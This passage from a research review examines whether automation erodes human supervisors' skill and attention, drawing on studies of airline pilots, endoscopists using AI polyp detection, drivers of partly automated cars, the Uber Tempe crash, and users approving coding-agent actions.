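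A larger experiment separated some of them. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) randomly selected 126 pilots and grouped them by rank (captain or first officer) and fleet (short-haul or long-haul). This let them compare pilots of the same rank who flew different routes. Fleet was the strongest predictor of accuracy, and long-haul pilots did worse. Recent flying predicted fine control significantly better than time since flight school, total experience or experience on the type of aircraft.

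According to the paper's subtitle, flight deck automation erodes these skills, but comparing fleets can't separate the effect of automation from that of flight schedules. Long-haul pilots use automation intensively, but they also make only a few flights a month, so even without autopilots they would have fewer landings to practise on than short-haul pilots. A better test would compare pilots who make the same number of flights but fly different amounts by hand.

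Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, gave pilots of such aircraft a demanding manual task in a simulator and looked at how much they had recently flown by hand. An examiner judged that a significant proportion of them flew the task poorly. Recent hand-flying influenced performance more than hand-flying over the longer term did. It affected how well the pilots held their airspeed, an ability that matters in many accidents involving manual flying.

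Ebbatson also measured how the pilots moved the controls. A large airliner responds slowly, so two pilots can follow almost the same path even if one makes a few smooth movements and the other constantly corrects. Frequency analysis separates the record of control movements into slow and fast components and measures how much each contributes. These measures were reliable and showed differences that the flight path alone did not. They are also closer to what Bainbridge meant when she wrote about gain and timing.

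Haslbeck and colleagues describe an older comparison that addresses automation more directly. In 1995, Veillette tested airline pilots in a simulator during the transition from conventional to automated flight decks. Pilots who were used to automation strayed further from the ideal path than the others did. The comparison would be difficult to repeat now, because both kinds of flight deck were in ordinary service then.

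Differences in scoring explain much of the apparent conflict between these results and the finding that 747 pilots' hand control was mostly intact. Casner and colleagues counted a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale, whereas Haslbeck and colleagues recorded every deviation and used the tighter licensing limit of one dot. A pilot could therefore become much less precise and still make no errors by Casner and colleagues' standard.

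The 747 experiment also had almost no chance of detecting an effect of recent practice on raw-data flying, because only two pilots practised it and fourteen didn't. With groups that small, a comparison can reliably detect only a very large difference, of more than two standard deviations. Failing to find a significant relationship there is therefore weak evidence against the clear one in the sample of 126.

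The experiments suggest that long-haul pilots who rarely fly by hand become less precise, and that some fall below the licensing standard, but that most can still control the aircraft. Their ability to keep track of the route without a computer seems to decline more. This fits the research on forgetting, in which procedures fade faster than steering. Bainbridge's concern may still be valid, since Ebbatson's results suggest that fine adjustments do depend on recent practice.

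### What accident reports can add

Accidents show what lost precision can look like outside a simulator. Ebbatson begins with an Airbus A321 returning to Nottingham East Midlands airport in good weather. The crew decided to fly the approach by hand but forgot to select the approach mode, so the flight director did not prompt them to descend and the aircraft ended up slightly high. They switched the flight director off and continued on raw data. They had enough distance left to correct the error, but the aircraft swung back and forth around the correct path, lost too much speed, landed heavily and struck its tail on the runway.

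Investigators found nothing wrong with the aircraft and judged the pilot's manual flying inadequate. The swings resemble those of the inexperienced operators Bainbridge described. But such a report doesn't establish that the pilot had once flown better, and even a skilled pilot can occasionally fly badly.

Larger collections of reports have the same limitation. In 2023 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, examined 77 accidents and 309 major incidents for signs of dependence on automation. An analyst coding such events has to decide from a written report whether the crew relied too much on the automation. The analyst already knows that the flight went wrong, and so may see ordinary reliance as excessive.

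Pilots can depend on automation without having lost manual skill. A crew that fails to notice falling airspeed may have excellent manual skills but not be watching, while another crew may notice at once but handle the recovery badly. Both might count as dependent on automation, but only the second suggests a lack of manual skill. To distinguish eroded skill from other forms of dependence, an analyst would need the pilots' earlier test scores and a record of how much they had recently flown by hand.

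### Doctors who used AI on some days

Doctors who use AI to search for growths in the bowel are useful to study because hospitals record the outcome of every examination. Researchers can therefore have hundreds of unaided results from before and after the AI was introduced. However, these doctors are not quite supervisors, because they still handle the instrument and look at the screen themselves.

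*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used such records from four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel and removes any adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

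In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. During a trial that followed, the system was on some days and off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

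Before AI was introduced, the endoscopists found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found an adenoma in 145 of 648 examinations (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower than before.

The main objection is that the patients changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. In the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025), a gastroenterologist at Stanford, argues that the adjustment probably did not remove every difference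 between the two groups of patients. Zhou also points out that nobody recorded how long the doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which affects how much they find.

The detection rate is the share of patients who have an adenoma multiplied by the chance that the doctor finds at least one in such a patient. Suppose that 40% of the earlier patients had an adenoma and the doctors found at least one in 71% of them, which gives a detection rate of 28.4%. If the doctors' skill stayed the same, the share of patients with adenomas would have to fall from 40% to about 31.5% for the detection rate to fall to 22.4%. That is a big change within six months, but a new mix of patients from a waiting list might explain at least part of it.

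The results on AI days make this explanation more plausible. With the system on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was still below their rate before they had AI. An earlier trial of the same device had found a relative improvement of about 20%. If skill and patients had both stayed the same, a similar improvement would have raised the rate to about 34%. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors had become so much less careful that they did worse even with help. (After adjustment, the gap between the AI days and the earlier period was not statistically significant.)

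Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that if using AI makes doctors worse when they work without it, trials that compare the two will exaggerate the benefit of AI. They respond to the concern that performance may simply have drifted over time by noting that they chose a short period and that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much within it. They also acknowledge that the largest falls occurred at centres that had started with high rates. This may partly be regression to the mean, since an unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary three months, with or without AI.

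If the effect is real, forgetting probably doesn't explain it, because the doctors did 648 of the 1,382 later examinations without AI and so still got plenty of unaided practice. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. If so, the doctors would need a reason to look carefully again, rather than the extra practice that would help someone who had lost the ability.

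### A follow-up in Norway

The largest direct follow-up so far found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of at least 5 mm. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

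| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's performance differed significantly between the periods before and after AI use. The less experienced group's final figure was higher, but the difference almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between doctors, partly because some of them did very few examinations in the last phase.

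"No significant change" does not rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from 24% lower odds to 12% higher. The lower end would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Six of the 13 doctors did worse after AI than before, five did better and two stayed about the same.

Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after the AI was withdrawn, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary and disappear once people work unaided again. The Polish situation is more relevant to supervisors, because a driver whose automation fails was probably using it the day before and has not had months of manual driving to recover.

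The two studies also measured different things. In Poland, the average number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063, so the decline may have been mainly in less serious growths. A measure that leaves out polyps smaller than 5 mm could easily miss such a decline.

Evidence from Japan is also reassuring. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes how Okumura and colleagues followed 53 endoscopists over three years and 4,712 colonoscopies, some done with AI and some without. In the examinations without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve, and those with low rates showed no significant change. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this the first robust evidence against deskilling, but notes that the study took place at a single centre, included no beginners, and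 had developers of the AI system among its researchers. Ordinary learning over three years could also hide a small loss of skill.

The editorial contrasts this with the Polish study, which it wrongly describes as finding a decline after AI was withdrawn, especially among less experienced doctors. All 19 Polish doctors were experienced, and none had stopped using AI.

A later letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), questions whether the detection rate is the right measure. It reports that the Japanese doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often in the examinations without AI, and suggests that AI may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. The patients were not randomly assigned, though, and an invasive cancer is often hard to miss, so some of the difference may reflect which patients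 were examined with AI. Still, a doctor could keep up a good detection rate by finding more tiny growths while missing more serious ones, and a test of erosion that counted only the rate would not detect this.

Direct evidence that AI has made doctors worse is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only the Polish study, and lists seasonal variation, changes in patients and trends over time as other possible explanations for its result. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then have both groups examine similar patients unaided. Nobody appears to have published such a trial for colonoscopy.

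### Drivers

There is even less evidence on drivers. Most of it concerns what people do in the minutes after they switch the automation off, rather than whether they lose skill over months of using it.

One German simulator experiment tested platooning, in which cars follow each other automatically at very short distances. Nineteen people drove 12 km by hand behind another car, then 33 km with the automation keeping them 0.3 seconds behind it (about 8 metres at 100 km/h), and then another 12 km by hand. Before the automated stretch, the drivers left an average gap of 2.7 seconds. Afterwards they left 2.1 seconds, which is about 17 metres less at 100 km/h, and a few came as close as half a second.

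A comparison group of 22 people who drove by hand throughout did not shorten their gaps in this way. The groups drove at different universities and the researchers added the comparison group later, so assignment was not random. Still, the short gaps seem to have carried over from the automation. The drivers may have become used to seeing the other car so close, or learned that nothing bad happened when it was.

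The comparison group was even more useful for interpreting the drivers' steering, because without it the results would have looked like a loss of skill. After the automated stretch, the car wandered more within its lane, with the standard deviation of its position rising from 18 to 22 cm. People who had driven by hand throughout also began to wander more, and the increase did not differ significantly between the groups, so long, boring driving is enough to explain it.

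The shorter gaps were not skill erosion either. The automated stretch lasted only about 20 minutes, and the drivers returned to roughly their earlier gap within 10 km. The effect matters for safety because someone who has just taken over may follow too closely without realising it. But it is almost no evidence of whether a person who uses automation every day for a year can still brake and steer well in an emergency.

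No published study seems to have measured drivers' manual skill before they started using automation and again after months of regular use. Claims that Level 2 or Level 3 systems are already eroding driving skill therefore rest mostly on evidence from pilots and general research on forgetting. Both make erosion plausible, especially for drivers who now rarely steer at high speed. But a driver who still steers by hand in town gets far more practice than a long-haul captain with three or four landings a month.

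Such a study would be difficult partly because it could need many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly 16 / d² people in each. If drivers lost accuracy at the average rate in the large review of procedural skills, they would lose 0.48 standard deviations in six months without practice, and 70 people in each group would be enough. If everyday driving by hand prevented three quarters of that loss, the difference would be only 0.12, and the study would need about 1,100 people in each group.

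Testing everyone beforehand would reduce the number of people needed, by about half if first and second scores had a correlation of 0.7. Researchers would also have to record how far each person drove by hand and on what kinds of road, because owning a car with automation is a poor measure of using it. The second test would need to score each person's first attempt, before they had warmed up.

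## Judging whether the supervisor will notice a failure

Supervisors who can still steer or fly well can use that skill only if they notice that the automation has failed. Sometimes an alarm alerts them. Tan and colleagues describe a harder case, in which the automation gets worse without any signal and the operator has to infer this from a few scattered errors while carrying on with the task. Suppose a software update increases a car's rate of serious mistakes from one every 20,000 km to one every 2,000 km. On average, the driver will travel 2,000 km before seeing any sign of the change.

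Psychologists have studied three ways a supervisor's attention can fail. It can decline with time on watch, move to other work because the automation seems reliable, or drift to unrelated thoughts. A test that reveals one of these problems can easily miss the others.

### Long watches

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why British radar operators missed more signals late in a shift. In his laboratory version of the job, people watched a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and pressed a key whenever it made a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than 25% in each later half hour.

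The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's ability to detect rare signals as they keep watching for them. According to *Underload on the Road* (2021), a review of research on partly automated driving, most of the decline happens in the first 15 minutes, and performance then levels off for the next 30 to 90 minutes.

People can miss more signals because they have become worse at telling signals from background or because they have become more reluctant to report one. Signal detection theory separates these explanations by counting false alarms as well as hits. Its measure of sensitivity is

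d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of real signals a person reports, F is the share of non-signals they report by mistake, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose an operator starts a shift with 84% hits and 2% false alarms, which gives a d′ of 3.05. An hour later the hits are down to 74%. If false alarms have fallen to 0.8%, d′ is still 3.05, and the operator has only become more cautious about raising the alarm. If false alarms are still at 2%, d′ has dropped to 2.70, and the operator really is worse at spotting trouble. An examiner who counts only the misses can't tell the two apart, although explaining the cost of a miss might help the cautious operator and a break might help the other one.

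Motorway driving with automation is much like Mackworth's task. *Underload on the Road* cites an analysis of one partly automated vehicle in which the driver had to act only once every 150 to 250 miles, or every two to four hours at motorway speed. *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018) tested the comparison with 22 people who watched the road for hazards for 40 minutes in a simulated automated car. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and took longer to respond to those they detected. They also rated the watching as demanding and stressful.

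The best evidence from real roads is Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues' *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*. Seventy-one people drove a Tesla Model 3, a Cadillac CT6, a Volvo XC90 and a Nissan Rogue, both by hand and with the Level 2 system on. While driving, they responded to a simple signal every few seconds, and the researchers compared their response times over eight consecutive periods. Average response times over the whole drive did not differ between the two modes, but responses slowed more over time with the automation on. Responses were slowest in the Volvo, which Biondi and colleagues attribute to differences in how the cars display information.

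The signals came every few seconds, much more often than automation fails, so this experiment measured general alertness rather than the detection of rare events. Slower responses are also ambiguous, because people slow down both when they are overloaded and when they have lost interest. Results also differ between studies. In another on-road experiment, 30 drivers responded more slowly with the automation on, but their responses became faster as the drive went on.

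A short, busy test, such as a half-hour driving exam with several takeover requests, will not reveal a vigilance decrement. The examiner needs at least half an hour in which nothing happens, followed by a failure the candidate has no reason to expect.

### Long reliable running

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) was the first study to measure its effect on performance. Forty people flew a simple computer flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored the engine instruments for malfunctions and fixed them. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

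For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed at either about 88% or about 56%. For the others, it switched between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability were catching about a third of the malfunctions that the routine missed, while people with variable reliability caught about four fifths.

The results were similar whether the constant level of reliability was high or low. This matters because people who see fewer failures have good reason to check less often. If a system fails ten times in 1,000 hours and the driver looks away 5% of the time, an average of half a failure will begin while the driver isn't looking. The average is the same if the system fails once in 1,000 hours and the driver looks away half the time. Looking away more from a more reliable system is therefore not complacency in itself. But the group whose system was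 56% reliable faced many failures and still missed most of them, so a sensible response to rare failures can't explain the result.

When watching the instruments was the participants' only task, they caught nearly every failure, however reliable the automation was. Complacency in this experiment therefore depended on divided attention. People shifted their attention from the automated task, which seemed not to need it, to the tasks that visibly did. A Level 2 driver with nothing else to do is more at risk from a vigilance decrement, while one using a phone is more at risk from complacency.

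Real automation is much more reliable than the routine in this experiment, which missed at least two malfunctions every ten minutes. The experiment shows that steady performance can make people less watchful within half an hour, but it doesn't show how often they will check a system that has worked for a year. To find out, an examiner would have to let the supervisor use the system for a long time, give them other work to do, and see how often they check it.

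### Wandering thoughts

People can keep their eyes on the instruments while thinking about something else. In *Thoughts in Flight* (2014), Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler periodically asked 18 airline pilots what they were thinking about as they flew a Boeing 747 simulator. With the higher of two levels of automation, the share of answers about the immediate task fell from 50% to 27%, and the share about the flight as a whole, such as planning ahead, rose from 29% to 56%, which is the shift designers hope automation will produce.

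But the pilots spent some of the freed time thinking about other things. When everything was going to plan, 21% of their thoughts were unrelated to the flight, compared with 7% when something was going wrong. The figure reached 25% when they were not interacting with the automation. These were professionals in a simulator with an experimenter beside them, so the figure may well be higher on an ordinary night flight.

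Mind wandering doesn't always do harm, since a pilot who daydreams in level cruise may come back to the task at the first odd sound. But in the related test of Boeing 747 pilots' flying skills, those whose thoughts wandered more also made more navigation errors. A camera that tracks a driver's eyes can't detect daydreaming if the driver is still looking at the road. An examiner can detect mind wandering only by interrupting people to ask, which may bring their attention back, or by testing whether they took in something they had apparently looked at.

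### Where drivers look and what they think they saw

Eye tracking can at least identify drivers who aren't looking. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, with 1,482 participants in total, that compared manual driving with Level 2 automation. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations. A positive number means more of the behaviour, or a higher workload, with the automation on.

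| Measure | Samples | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking away from the road and mirrors | 17 | 0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Doing other tasks, all studies | 10 | 0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |
| Doing other tasks, simulators only | 3 | 0.76 | 0.48 to 1.03 |
| Doing other tasks, real roads only | 7 | 0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |
| Mental workload | 26 | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |

The first result is the best supported. The effect is medium-sized, and Vasta and Biondi found no sign that journals had published only the studies with large effects. They did find such signs for the results on other tasks and workload. The increase in other tasks also comes mainly from three simulator samples, in which nobody could get hurt, and it was not statistically significant on real roads.

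Studies of where drivers look have also produced conflicting results. In a long-term study on real roads, one group of 30 drivers looked away more with the automation on, but another group of 120 did not. In a simulator study of 32 people, those with automation spent more time than manual drivers looking at clues to what the traffic would do next. Automation can free a driver to look further ahead, and some drivers use it that way. The average is therefore a poor guide to a particular supervisor.

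Drivers often believe that automation makes them more aware. In *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, an interview study, Tesla users said they could monitor their surroundings better with Autopilot on than when driving manually. They may be right, since other studies have sometimes found better situation awareness with automation. But an experiment at Macquarie University suggests that such reports can be badly wrong.

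*Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes an experiment led by George Nasser. People drove about 6 km in a simulator, with or without automation, rated their own situation awareness and responded to hazards. Some hazards came with a warning, such as another car's indicator, while others were sudden, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign. Drivers with automation rated their awareness higher than manual drivers, but travelled further before responding to both kinds of hazard.

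A 6 km drive at 60 km/h takes six minutes, which is probably too short for a long watch to explain much of the delay, so giving up control seems to cause some delay almost immediately. Downes gives no sample size and doesn't say how much further the drivers travelled, so the experiment is better evidence that the mismatch exists than of how large it is. A person judging a supervisor should give very little weight to the supervisor's claim to have been paying attention.

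### Whether expertise protects

It seems reasonable to expect experts to notice more, since they recognise patterns and use cues better. An experienced driver knows where trouble usually starts, and can check a slip road or a line of brake lights with one short glance.

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the evidence and concluded that complacency affects both experts and beginners, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They concluded that automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it, also affects both groups, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. Some kinds of training can still help. In a study by Manzey and other colleagues, trainees who experienced failures of an automated aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though some followed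 it even when it was wrong.

These findings are compatible with the research on pattern recognition, because noticing a failure takes two steps:

P(notice) = P(looking in time) × P(recognising the failure when looking)

Expertise mainly improves a driver's chance of recognising a failure when they are looking. Suppose an expert who has come to trust the system is looking in time for only 60% of failures and recognises 95% of those. The expert will notice 57% of all failures. A less knowledgeable but warier driver who is looking in time for 80% and recognises 75% of those will notice 60%. Knowing when a failure is likely can also improve a driver's chance of looking in time, but only if the driver acts on that knowledge.

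He and Donmez (2019), in *The Influence of Driving Experience on Distraction Engagement in Automated Vehicles*, found that driving experience was associated with safer glances. In a simulator, 32 people could choose to do a touchscreen task that involved picking out phrases from a list, much as a driver searches for a song. Half were novices who had held a licence for less than three years, and half had held one for at least eight. In each group, eight drove by hand and eight used Level 2 automation.

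When driving by hand, the novices and the experienced drivers tapped the screen about equally often. With automation, the novices tapped it 58% more often than the experienced drivers (95% confidence interval 7% to 133%). Across both modes, the experienced drivers glanced at the screen more often than the novices, so counting glances without timing them would have made the experienced drivers look worse. But they had 62% fewer glances of more than two seconds, the length that researchers associate with a much higher crash risk in manual driving.

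Each cell had only eight people, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. Among the drivers who used automation, the experienced ones were on average about 16 years older than the novices, so age may explain part of the difference. He and Donmez tested the manual drivers about four months before the others. They did not analyse whether the glances affected anyone's driving. Before the test, they showed everyone in the automated group a failure, which may have made those drivers more careful than they would be in everyday driving.

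Young and Stanton's *What's skill got to do with it?* compared four levels of skill, from people who had never driven to drivers with advanced training, at four levels of automation. Skill made little difference to how hard participants said they were working, but it did affect how much spare attention they had for a second task. When the car controlled its own speed, the people who had never driven gained the most spare attention, as one would expect if they had been using most of their attention on the pedals. The second task measured spare attention, so the experiment does not show whether people would use that attention to watch the road.

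Driving experience and experience with automation may have opposite effects on supervision. A study that autoevolution reproduces in *Giant pink teddy strapped on a car determines situational awareness in drivers* suggests that drivers new to Level 2 automation may have less attention left for the road because the system takes up so much of it. The study also cites evidence that drivers who know adaptive cruise control step in more effectively when it reaches its limits. But in several of the studies that Vasta and Biondi review, drivers who were used to Level 2 spent more time on other tasks while it was on. Such drivers may understand the system better but watch it less. Years of driving should therefore be assessed separately from months of trouble-free automation, which are not necessarily reassuring.

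### The death of a pedestrian in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving system, had an operator in the driver's seat whose job was to watch the road and take over if the system made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its report in 2019.

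The operator had received training for the job, and company rules banned using a phone while driving. She had covered the same route in automated mode 73 times before. That evening the system had been driving for 19 minutes. The NTSB found that a television programme was streaming on her phone, and that she had spent about a third of the trip looking towards the bottom of the centre console.

| Time before impact | What happened |
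|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looked down |
| 5.6 seconds | The system detected an object but did not identify it as a pedestrian |
| 1.2 seconds | The system determined that a collision was imminent, and a programmed one-second delay began |
| About 1 second | The operator looked up |
| 0.2 seconds | The system sounded an alert and began to slow the car |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator took hold of the steering wheel |

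The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h), so it covered nearly 100 metres while the operator was looking down. At that speed, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, stops in about 57 metres. An operator who recognised the danger three seconds before impact could therefore have stopped in time, but by the time this operator looked up, it was too late to stop. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

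The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it also blamed the company. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one a few months earlier. The remaining operator also had to check messages on a screen in the centre of the dashboard and mark events for engineers to review, so the job required some glances away from the road. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking for when Uber's system was driving. The one-second delay was meant to prevent unnecessary braking, and the design relied on the operator to act during that second but did not alert her. Cameras inside the car recorded operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings.

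Complacency is a plausible explanation, since the operator had another task and the earlier runs had given her little reason to worry. But she also broke a rule she knew, and we can't tell from one crash how much of her behaviour came from the automation and how much from her own habits. If she had looked away as often on earlier trips, a manager who watched an hour of the recordings before the crash would have learned more about her reliability than from her training record. Uber later put a second operator back in each car and began monitoring operators in real time.

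### Users of coding agents

Software development now provides far more records of how people supervise automation. A coding agent is an AI system that writes code and runs commands on a user's computer. The user can approve each action in advance, or let the agent work and interrupt if something looks wrong. The user doesn't have to steer anything but must still notice the rare action that would do damage.

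Data from Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, suggest that people supervise differently as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent act without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt more often, at about 9% of work steps, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that beginners check each step beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when there is a problem.

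That may be right, but these figures don't measure how well anyone supervises. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026, reprinted in The Greek Courier) notes that the product asks for approval of every action by default, so some of the change may be users adjusting the settings to suit themselves. More interruptions could mean that experienced users catch more mistakes, or that they give the agent harder work and it makes more mistakes. People who dislike the agent are also unlikely to reach 750 sessions.

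Approval rates have the same weakness. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. If 3% of the requests were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would reject exactly those and approve 97%. A reviewer who rejected 3% of requests at random would also approve 97%, including 97% of the dangerous ones. Telling the two reviewers apart requires knowing which requests were dangerous.

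In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, a research company working for Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Only 143, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The decline resembles a vigilance decrement, though the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing most human approvals with an automated check. Its users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests that they pay more attention to larger decisions. But people can reject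 a plan because they prefer another approach, without having found a mistake.

Knowledge of the task seems to help once trouble is visible. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions, in which an AI model rated each user's expertise at the task and judged whether the session succeeded. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of novices' sessions ended in success that the model could verify, compared with 15% of experts' sessions. But the model based its expertise ratings partly on whether users corrected the agent, so good supervision was part of the definition of an expert. A session can also end successfully even if the user never noticed a dangerous command.

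Planted failures would also suit other supervisors, provided the failures are harmless. Airport X-ray machines occasionally add the image of a weapon to a real bag, and managers record whether the screener reports it. It is hard to choose how often to plant failures. In a laboratory search task that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A supervisor who sees a planted failure every day is therefore likely to miss a smaller share of failures than one who sees a real failure once a year.

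## Allowing enough time for a takeover

A supervisor who realises that something is wrong still needs time to take control and deal with it. The time budget begins when the automation issues a takeover request, but if the automation fails without warning, part of the budget is gone before the supervisor notices. Most research on takeover time covers the easier case, where there is a request. Researchers put drivers in a simulated Level 3 car, give them something to read or watch, and sound an alarm when an obstacle is a few seconds ahead.

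### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a driver is reading email on a tablet when the car chimes because a broken-down lorry is blocking the lane. The driver has to hear the chime and realise what it means, look up, put down the tablet and get back into a driving position. They also have to work out how far away the lorry is, whether there is a gap in the next lane, and how fast the cars behind are approaching. Then they must choose between braking and changing lanes, carry out the manoeuvre and steady the car afterwards. These steps overlap, since most people reach for the wheel while still looking around.

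Takeover time covers only part of this sequence. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, defines it as the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input. Researchers usually count an input once the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10%. The measure leaves out how safely the driver responds, so a driver who immediately grabs the wheel and swerves into another car would still have a short takeover time.

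The time budget also has to include a buffer for the rest of the manoeuvre:

time budget = takeover time + buffer

Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6 seconds from ten studies that recommended a budget. They suggest that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time. This suggestion warrants caution because the recommendations depend on which budgets the researchers tested. In eight of the eleven studies in the review's table of budgets, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. An experiment that compares budgets of 4 and 7 seconds can show that 7 is better, but it can't show whether 12 would be better still.

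### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest analysis of takeover times. It covers 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in simulators. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each set of conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The overall average was 2.72 seconds.

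Much of this spread comes from differences in what the researchers asked people to do. The slowest average was from an experiment in which drivers saw a 60-second countdown and had no reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same study to isolate the effect of each condition.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Long time budget rather than a short one | 1.35 s slower | 6 or more |
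| Holding a device rather than having free hands | 1.33 s slower | 6 or more |
| Hands-free visual task rather than no task | 0.29 s slower | 6 or more |
| Second takeover rather than the first | 1.00 s faster | 6 or more |
| Takeover request rather than none | 0.58 s faster | 6 or more |
| Eyes closed beforehand rather than alert with no task | 1.19 s slower | 5 or fewer |
| Other traffic rather than an empty road | 0.49 s slower | 5 or fewer |
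| Request with sound rather than only a visual signal | 1.41 s faster | 5 or fewer |

Zhang and colleagues explain the first result by distinguishing how fast people can act from how fast they choose to act. A driver with 20 seconds to spare may check the mirrors and adjust the seat before touching the wheel. So a driver who takes 5 seconds in a relaxed test may not have needed that long. Responding within 2 seconds in an emergency also doesn't show that the driver had enough time to understand the road.

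In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton measured how long 26 drivers took to resume control when there was no time pressure, as when a car is approaching a planned motorway exit. They took substantially longer than drivers in earlier published experiments. Drivers were slower after reading a newspaper than after monitoring the system, and their times varied more.

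Holding a device seems to delay a takeover mainly because the driver has to move their arms back to the wheel, which can take longer than perceiving and understanding the request. A phone on a fixed mount may therefore cause less delay than a handheld one, although the driver is looking away from the road in both cases.

The overall average takeover time of 2.72 seconds is probably too low for a supervisor's first real emergency. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in more than one condition, and drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over. Researchers also had to leave out people who never responded and so had no takeover time.

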